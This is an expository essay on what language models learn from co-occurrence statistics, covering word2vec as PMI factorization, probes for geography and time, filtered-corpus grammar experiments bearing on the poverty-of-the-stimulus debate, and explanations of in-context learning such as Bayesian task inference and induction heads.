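Word2vec learns word vectors without making an explicit table. In its best-known version, it trains on pairs of words that occurred near each other, mixed with k times as many pairs made by drawing words at random. For each pair, it multiplies the two words' vectors number by number and adds up the results. This sum, w·c, is the model's estimate of the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these estimates.

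For any pair of words, the correct odds are the number of real pairs divided by the number of random ones. Random pairs occur in proportion to k × P(w) × P(c), so a perfect model would have

w·c = log [P(w, c) / (k × P(w) × P(c))] = PMI(w, c) − log k

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Word2vec approximates a table of PMI values by multiplying two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors. Latent semantic analysis also factorizes a table, although its entries and training differ. The equation would hold exactly only if the vectors were long enough to fit every pair separately. Because each word gets only a few hundred numbers, words with similar neighbours have to end up with similar vectors.

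The PMI of a pair that never occurs is minus infinity, which no vectors can match. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer description of what word2vec learns in practice. If r is the ratio inside the logarithm of the PMI, the table's entry is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). This is close to the natural logarithm of r when r is near 1, but for an unseen pair, where r is 0, it is only −2.

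Word2vec became famous for analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving something close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives them from a model in which each word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. If each attribute affects co-occurrence separately, the PMI is a sum of terms for each attribute, so changing "female" shifts a word's PMI values by the same amounts whether or not the word is royal. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this line of work to next-token prediction, where concepts also emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data.

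### Predicting which materials researchers would study

Developers of systems like Swanson's often tested them on whether they could rediscover his findings. Bekhuis suggested a broader test, in which researchers give a system the literature up to a cut-off date and check its suggestions against later work. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues published such a test in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature*.

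They collected about 3.3 million abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and used word2vec to learn word vectors from the relevant ones. They then ranked materials by how close the vectors for their chemical formulas were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some highly ranked materials had never appeared in an abstract alongside that word. Other words linked them to it, such as "chalcogenide", a class of compounds, and "band gap", an electronic property.

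For the historical test, the team trained models on abstracts published up to various years from 2000 onwards and took the top 50 materials that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectrics. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Many random materials are poor candidates, for example because they are metals. The factor was three when the comparison was limited to materials that calculations showed to have a band gap.

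These factors measure what researchers chose to study, not what works. A chemist who had read the same abstracts might have noticed the same associations and chosen the same materials. The team also compared the rankings with physical calculations of the power factor, a measure of how much electrical power a thermoelectric can deliver. The average power factor of the top ten new candidates was 3.6 times the average for all candidates and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics. This is better evidence about the materials, though the calculations are approximate and ten materials is a small sample.

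### Maps from text

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used latent semantic analysis to measure how similarly newspaper text used the names of the 50 largest cities in the United States. They then placed the cities on a plane so that those with more similar usage were closer together. The cities' positions correlated with their real latitudes and longitudes, roughly as well as people's own estimates did. Counting how often city names occurred together also worked. Since this method of placing cities uses only similarities, its map can come out rotated or mirrored, and someone has to rotate or flip it to match a real map.

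In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such a map inside Llama-2, a family of large language models made by Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the models' internal activity as numbers, and trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers. On places the probe had not trained on, R² was between 0.88 and 0.91, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average location and 1 means no error. For the year historical figures died, R² was between 0.79 and 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned coherent representations of the world, not just superficial statistics.

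They did not run the same test on plain word vectors, but Barenholtz (2026) did in *World Properties without World Models*, using their data and a similar probe. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. An averaged vector can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. The table shows results for the places and people that had such a vector.

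| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match the language model Pythia on R² for places and come close to Llama-2 on years of death. They have an advantage because someone has already matched each name to the right place or person, and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test data. Even so, fixed vectors based on co-occurrence and links reproduce most of the result.

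A high R² also doesn't require distinguishing between places in the same country. Predicting the average location of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz removed the information about countries from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe, the correlation rose to 0.55, so the model does contain some information about location within countries.

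With either kind of representation, probes could not locate places on a continent missing from their training examples. A probe trained without any places in the Americas typically misplaced them by about 140 degrees of longitude with GloVe and 150 with Llama-2. The coordinates in these experiments come from the probe's training examples, and the vectors mainly show which places resemble one another. Some clues to longitude are unexpected, as names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west to those of American universities such as "purdue".

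Most of the information the probes recover is therefore in the co-occurrence counts, and a simple factorization can extract much of it. Llama-2 adds precision, perhaps by using longer contexts or by distinguishing places that share a name. However, none of these experiments shows that the text omitted the locations. Wikipedia gives a town's country and often its coordinates.

### Months without their neighbours

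Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that the vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. To test whether this only reflected how often neighbouring months occur together, they set every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, the value for unrelated words. The circle remained when they used vectors of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

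The order of the months could be recovered from other words that occur with them. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common, and its probability varies over the year:

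P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, their joint probability is the average over the year of the product of their separate probabilities. The terms with a single g average to zero, which leaves

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is the average product of the two seasonal curves. The PMI then depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. Because thousands of entries in the table follow this pattern, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes it.

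The corpus still contained sentences that list the months in order, and only their contribution to the month pairs was missing from the table. The experiment therefore shows that the order can be recovered from indirect evidence of the kind the travel notes gave about temperature.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to the night sky. They recovered the positions of celestial objects from word counts in only four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 tokens, and compared them with the real positions. The average cosine was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they had chosen books that work as star guides and so tell readers which stars are near each other.

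These researchers agree that statistics of the text produce much of the structure, but they draw different conclusions. Karkada and colleagues think that models trained only on text develop a form of perceptual grounding, such as arranging colours in a wheel, though what text can teach about the senses is a separate dispute. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe cannot distinguish a model of the world from word associations, and proposes testing models on places whose names conflict with their described locations. For example, if a story puts a town called New Oslo in Chile, averaged word vectors for the name would still place it nearer Norway, while a model that used the story's description would place it in South America.

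## 2016 to 2026: grammar learned without direct examples

The maps and calendars in the last section came from which words occur near one another, regardless of order. Grammar also depends on word order and how words group into phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. According to Futrell and Mahowald, neural networks showed the rudiments of such agreement by 2016.

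Researchers usually test this with two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability. Comparing sentences that differ in more ways can mislead, because probability also depends on word frequency and sentence length. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ but the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because the second sentence has rarer words.

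Passing a grammar test means less if the training corpus contained many similar sentences, so researchers also test models on sentence types missing from it. Linguists had long asked whether children can learn grammar without direct examples.

### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "Those are your checkers" into "Are those your checkers?" A child who hears such questions could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, a rule based on word order, or to move the main clause's auxiliary there, a rule based on sentence structure. Both rules give the same result for nearly all the questions people ask.

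The two rules give different questions for "The boy who has talked can read". The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary, "has", which belongs to the clause describing the boy, and gives "Has the boy who talked can read?" The structural rule moves the main auxiliary, "can", and gives "Can the boy who has talked read?" Only questions with an extra auxiliary inside the subject can directly distinguish the rules.

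Adults rarely talk to small children like this. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) reports that sentences in a large American collection of speech to children average five words. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences children hear would decide the question. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) counted 0.22% in their study, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. At five words per sentence, even 0.1% would be 2,000 sentences in ten million words, so the dispute is partly about how many examples a learner needs.

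Children seem to choose the structural rule anyway. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to five followed it far more often than the word-order rule. Many of their mistakes repeated the correct auxiliary, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?"

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from such cases, where what children hear fits several rules, yet they reliably arrive at the same one. Proponents conclude that children must have inborn biases specific to language, because it is unclear how a general-purpose learner could do this. Unlike Gold's theorem, the argument is partly a claim about the sentences children actually hear.

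Critics can question whether children's input is so poor. Sentences of other types may provide indirect evidence, for instance by showing that English treats "the boy who has talked" as a unit. Critics can also accept that children need a bias but deny that it has to be specific to language.

### A beautiful five days

Researchers can control a model's training corpus more completely than they can control what a child hears. They remove every instance of a construction, train a model from scratch and test whether it still assigns a higher probability to the correct form than to an incorrect one. If it does, it must have relied on other sentences and its own biases.

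*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers usually come before adjectives. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million tokens. It contained 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

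The test used 2,027 phrases that were not in the corpus. To get an item right, a model had to score the correct phrase above four altered versions. One version swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. The score was the log-probability per token, corrected for word frequency. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases got 47%.

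Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A random ranking of all five versions would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The score of 47% is well above both figures. Models that only counted sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

They also replaced the real phrases with a scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus got 37% right when tested on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real English order, which they had never seen. So the rest of the corpus favoured the English order. To check whether a few overlooked phrases could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald added 300 scrambled phrases to a corpus without the real ones, and the models' scores hardly changed.

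To find out which sentences had helped, they removed related constructions as well:

| Also removed or changed | Example | Instances | Effect on the unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words before an adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and so on before a plural | a few plums | 55,373 | large |
| All plural amounts treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large |
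| The excess of adjectives over numbers after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | large |
| Random sentences, as a control | | 571,874 | smaller |

Phrases that look most like the unseen ones, such as "the usual forty dollars", contributed almost nothing. Sentences that treat an amount as one thing, such as "a few days is all we need", did help, and removing them made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. A simpler kind of evidence was that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Evening out that difference also affected the model that counted four-word sequences, which the other removals mostly did not affect.

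The models also learned limits on the construction. People reject "a blue five pencils", and models that had never seen the construction gave such phrases lower scores. But the tests only compared the scores of different forms, and did not measure whether the models could interpret them.

### Fifteen constructions

*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 15 grammatical phenomena, using English Wikipedia text. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The transformers predicted text better, but the two types did about equally well on the constructions removed from their training text. Removing the constructions generally reduced accuracy only slightly. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) concludes from the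 same experiments that memorization alone cannot explain the models' success.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the filters for some phenomena, including the passive, removed the construction only where it contained words from the test. The models tested on passives were still trained on other passives, so they had to apply a known pattern to new words, which is easier than learning a pattern from other constructions.

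Dai and colleagues also looked for the indirect evidence without first guessing what it would be. They trained models with about 67 million parameters on the same kind of corpus. For each training sentence, they estimated how much the model's preference for grammatical test sentences would change if that sentence counted slightly more in training. They left out direct examples, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained new models without them.

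Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points across all 15 phenomena, with a median of about 12. The direct examples stayed in the corpus, so indirect evidence evidently matters even when a model has both. The losses were generally largest for phenomena the models had not learned well to begin with. On one type of question, a model trained on the full corpus was right only 31% of the time.

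The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did. They were much more similar to it in structure, and were 4.7 times as likely as random sentences to meet some of the conditions that define a construction. Their effect was also fairly specific. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon typically lowered the score on that phenomenon by 11.4 points and the score on another by 0.3 points.

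For five phenomena, removing 60,000 indirect sentences hurt performance more than removing 60,000 direct examples. The comparison is biased towards the indirect evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. They also list constructions on which other researchers found that models fail to generalize, so success on the 15 phenomena they tested does not extend to all of grammar.

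### How distant words reveal nested structure

A theory of learning from correlations suggests how a model could discover nested phrases from a line of words alone. An invented language with two levels can illustrate it. Every sentence has a season, winter or summer, and contains two phrases of two words each. Each phrase takes the sentence's season three times out of four and the opposite season otherwise. Each word takes its phrase's season with the same odds. The learner sees only the four words, each typical of winter or summer.

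Two words in the same phrase match in season 62.5% of the time, because both follow the phrase's season in 9/16 of cases and neither does in 1/16. Two words from different phrases are connected only through the sentence and match 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated words. The learner can therefore work out that the first two words belong together, that the last two do as well, and that the two pairs are connected.

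The weaker pattern takes more data to detect. Over n sentences, the observed share of matches typically differs from the true share by about 0.5/√n. The learner needs 64 sentences for the excess over 50% to be twice this error when the words are in the same phrase, and 1,024 when they are in different phrases. A third level of nesting would require 16,384. Each added level multiplies the data needed by 16 in this language, though the factor would be different in others.

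Finding the phrases first makes the next level easier to learn. When both words of a phrase are wintry, the phrase is wintry 90% of the time, so a learner can guess the whole phrase's type from its words. If it compares these guesses, using only sentences in which the two words of each phrase agree, it needs about 400 sentences to detect the connection instead of 1,024.

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated the correlations in artificial languages generated by probabilistic context-free grammars. In these languages, a larger training set lets a model detect correlations over longer distances, which reveal deeper latent variables. They conjectured that the relationship between training set size and the distance of detectable correlations also holds for real text. This conjecture predicts how the benefit of extra data depends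 on the amount of context a model can use, and tests on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia confirmed the prediction.

In the example above, the learner always knows where a phrase could begin and end, which a reader of English does not. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extended the theory to languages in which a string of words can be ambiguous. Correlations at other scales help to settle which grouping is right, and experiments with transformers and another type of network supported the paper's predictions. These languages are still much simpler than English, where meaning and knowledge of the world also affect which words occur together.

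### Models that learn the word-order rule

If deeper structure takes more data to learn, a model may learn to predict text well from a corpus that is too small to teach it the structural rule for questions. Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 8.5 million words of speech addressed to American children. Both predicted new sentences from such speech better than a model that counted sequences of up to five words.

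The researchers gave the models six possible questions based on sentences like "The dog who has seen a boy did try". The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the models' second least common choice. They most often gave the highest probability to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary and deletes the main auxiliary. In more than 70% of cases, their choice depended at least partly on word order.

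In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 examples from speech to children. The models almost always chose the right first word for ordinary questions. When the word-order rule and the structural rule gave different answers, the models followed the word-order rule more often, though their choices also depended on which auxiliaries were in the sentence. Training them first to predict the whole corpus did not reliably help.

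Yedetore and colleagues think this makes an inborn bias towards structure more likely. If speech to children contained clear evidence for the structural rule, they argue, some of the best general-purpose learners available should have learned it. But these networks may need more text than children do, and their 8.5 million words of training text is slightly below the low end of estimates of what American children hear by age three. The transcripts also leave out intonation, gestures and everything else the child can see.

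Futrell and Mahowald report that a more realistic training objective led networks to learn the structural rule in a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues. Earlier networks had learned a word-order rule from the same data.

Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 100 million words and tested question formation and three other phenomena that linguists use in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. The corpora of up to 50 million words were mostly transcribed speech. Even models trained on 10 million words did better than chance, but each test item offered only two sentences, which is easier than choosing the right one of six. The models also improved more slowly than children as the number of words grew, though the comparison is inexact because the test methods differed.

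### Impossible languages

Linguists have also objected that language models learn too much. Noam Chomsky and others argue that humans' inborn biases rule out certain languages, such as those whose rules depend on counting words. They say we can learn little about people from a model that learns such "impossible" languages as easily as English.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on English text and on systematically altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed but very complicated rule. Another put an agreement marker four tokens away from the verb. They designed the altered text to be as predictable overall as English, but the models consistently learned English faster.

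Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell have argued that only two of the altered languages were harder to learn than English, and that the models need no linguistic biases. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the original paper, reply that all the altered languages were harder. They attribute the difference to biases that suit language and may also be useful for other tasks.

One such bias is towards languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Many of the altered languages separated these words. The models' preference for English may therefore have little to do with phrases inside phrases. The experiments also tested only one architecture, and every altered language was made from English.

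People might not pass this test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Adults in a laboratory may be solving a puzzle rather than acquiring a language in the usual way, so the study doesn't settle what children can learn. But the finding makes it hard to dismiss models merely because they can learn unnatural rules.

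### What models can tell linguists about people

Futrell and Mahowald think that language models cannot replace linguistic theory but can inform it, because they are working examples of how something can learn grammatical structure. Linguists used to reason that a learner must be unable to consider most possible grammars, or it would settle on a wrong one that happened to fit what it had heard. Large neural networks can represent an enormous range of patterns and even memorize their training data, yet they often generalize well because they favor simpler patterns without ruling out complex ones. Humans may still have a strict limit on possible grammars, but learning does not logically require one.

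Critics reply that a model's success may not be evidence about how the human mind works. They compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to describe the planets' motions. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, so their success does not explain why planets move as they do. The objection is weaker if some languages are harder for models to learn than others, as Kallini and colleagues found, but models could still produce the same sentences as people through a different mechanism.

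The objection about data is more serious for the largest models, which train on far more text than any child hears. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age five, and Futrell and Mahowald accept that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument still applies here. The objection is weaker against the work on "a beautiful five days", which used about as much language as a person might encounter by early adolescence. That experiment shows that a learner without built-in grammar can acquire a rare construction from related ones on a human-scale amount of text, though it cannot show that children learn it the same way.

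If inborn grammar explains children's efficiency, building some grammatical structure into a model should make it learn more like a child. Futrell and Mahowald report that such models need somewhat less data but remain far behind people. Yang and colleagues tried three biases, two of them specific to language, and found that these improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the phenomena central to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

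## 2020 to 2026: performing new tasks from examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. If a user typed some English words with their French translations and then an English word alone, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French translation. In this process, called in-context learning, the examples are part of the text the model is continuing, and its weights do not change.

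Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a model further on thousands of examples of each task. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, and sometimes only an instruction. It was a base model, so post-training cannot explain how it performed these tasks.

### Sums and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on several kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. With examples in the prompt, it solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions.

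The researchers then searched the corpus for the three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000. The search would have missed the same sum in an invoice or a column of figures, but the result makes it unlikely that GPT-3 had stored most of the answers. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

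These sums were new instances of a familiar task, but some of the word puzzles were stranger. In one, GPT-3 had to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved 67% of these after seeing 100 examples and 8% with only an instruction. For words with their letters rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", the figures were about 38% and 4%. It almost never recovered a word spelled backwards.

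Brown and colleagues thought these puzzles were unlikely to appear in the corpus but could not confirm it. They also left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks from its training. Researchers later ran a cleaner test by showing Python code to a model trained only on text up to 1930.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus. They counted how often each number occurs in the corpus and compared the counts with the model's accuracy.

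With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right on average. It was 78 percentage points more accurate when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, the average was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Its accuracy at multiplying by 23 and by 24 differed by more than 20 points, although even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the corpus.

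Someone who knows how to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. Razeghi and colleagues therefore question how far such models generalize beyond their training data, but they do not claim that frequency causes the difference. Common numbers include many small and round ones, which are easier to multiply by almost any method. The gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, it got every answer right.

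These results are consistent with the search of GPT-3's corpus, because a model might store few complete sums and still calculate more reliably with numbers it has seen more often.

### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Few documents look like this, but biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that works out what kind of document it is reading can predict the next word better. The kind of document is a latent variable, and the model can infer it from a prompt in the same way:

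P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over the tasks

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold", "big, small" and "early, late". The task might be to give the opposite of each word, with a prior probability of 0.1, or to give any related word, with a prior probability of 0.9. Each answer in the prompt has a probability of 0.8 under the first task and 0.2 under the second, so each example multiplies the odds of the first task by four. Those odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 64 to 9 after three examples, which is a probability of 64/73, or about 0.88.

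| Examples seen | Probability that the task is opposites | Probability of "short" after "tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last column assumes that "short" has the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the two tasks. The model's answer changes a lot, although the model has learned nothing new about the word "tall".

The joins between examples in a prompt could also mislead the model about the task, because ordinary text rarely jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. Suppose an example favours the right task over a rival by a factor of four. If the join were half as likely under the right task as under the rival, the example and join together would still double the odds of the right task. If the join were one-eighth as likely, they would halve the odds. Xie and colleagues proved that if the evidence in each example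 outweighs the error from the joins, the predictions become as accurate as possible with enough examples. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the task is one of those behind the training text.

They tested the idea on an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens, generated from five latent concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned from examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed in the transformers they tested when the corpus came from a single concept or from random transitions between tokens. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts missing from the corpus. On this account, the examples help a model select a task it could already perform.

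Later research complicates both parts of the explanation. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled classes of mathematical functions they had not been trained on. So the failure on new concepts that Xie and colleagues found in their experiment is not a general limit.

Researchers also disagree about whether real models are Bayesian. When the order of the examples carries no information, each probability a Bayesian assigns must equal the average of the values it could take after more examples, weighted by how likely those values are. In the example above, the first pair has a 0.26 probability of showing an opposite, which would raise the probability of the opposites task from 0.1 to 0.31. Otherwise it would fall to 0.03. The weighted average is 0.1 again. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on getting prior probabilities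 from language models, cites both evidence that the models violate this rule and work that finds in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning. A violation rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model could still use the examples to identify the task in a rougher way.

### What kind of text teaches it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the features of training data that make a model use its context. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, to predict the label of the final character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look for an earlier copy of the character in the sequence. The test used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which a model could only get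 right by using the earlier copies.

In-context learning improved when characters came in bursts, with several copies of the same one in a sequence. It also improved when the researchers increased the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Ordinary text also has many rare words that come in bursts. A surname that is rare in the corpus may appear ten times in one news story, so looking back at the start of the story helps a model much more than memorizing facts about the name.

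A single model could both look back and memorize when a few characters were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in natural languages, but not when all the characters were equally common. LSTMs failed to learn from context in these experiments, though they did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' corpus, so the effect of the architecture depends on the data. Because the experiments used images, they cannot show how much bursts matter in real text.

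Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) worked with web text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text. One medical passage, for example, contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers trained a model for one step on the first phrase and measured how much this helped it to predict the last token of the second:

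strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

The researchers then replaced the last token of the second phrase in the strongest pairs with a random one, and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. The models' accuracy on tasks given through examples was 51% lower than that of models trained on the original text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced accuracy by only 2%. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded simple repetitions.

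This is strong evidence that parallel structures matter, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The models had already learned from ordinary text, and the random tokens taught them that patterns break off. A model trained without parallel structures from the start might behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that ordinary prose, as well as lists of questions and answers that look like prompts, contains many small demonstrations of how to continue a pattern.

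### Induction heads

Researchers have also found part of the mechanism that models use to learn from examples in the prompt. Transformers contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence.

Suppose a story mentions "Ottoline Varga" and later repeats "Ottoline", and each name is one token. The first head has already copied information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Varga" records that "Ottoline" came before it. When "Ottoline" appears again, the other head, called the induction head, uses this information to locate "Varga" and raises the probability that "Varga" comes next.

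The model learns the procedure from the corpus, but it works for any pair of tokens in the prompt, including random ones that never occur together in the corpus. A table of word pairs like Shannon's can't complete a new name, whereas an induction head can after the name has appeared once in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

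The researchers suggested that similar heads account for most in-context learning in large models, by matching tokens that are alike as well as identical ones. Such a head might treat "tall" as similar to "big" and attend to the answer that followed "big". Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences.

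In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how these heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time before the head appeared grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadrupled this time.

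### Translations nobody had noticed

Language models could translate even though their developers had not deliberately trained them on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used software to find passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages, then searched these passages for sentences that were translations of each other.

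About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. These passages contained more than 30 million translated pairs, including thousands for even the rarest languages. Many were good enough to train a translation system from scratch. A French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

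Some of the pairs had labels such as "French:", the format researchers were using in their prompts. Others were labeled with the language's own name, such as "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues used these native names in prompts without examples, PaLM's translations out of English improved considerably, mostly because it wrote in the right language more often. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made almost no difference, which fits the idea that examples help the model identify the task.

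To measure how much the translations mattered, the researchers trained smaller models with and without them. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Model size | Examples in prompt | Full corpus | Translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
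| 8 billion parameters | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Translated passages made up only 0.5% of the training data, but the smaller model depended on them heavily. The larger model lost much less without them. With no examples in the prompt, it still scored 17.3 after the researchers removed all the text they could identify as bilingual or foreign. Some foreign text certainly remained, because the software used to detect it made mistakes, and the larger model may have made better use of what was left.

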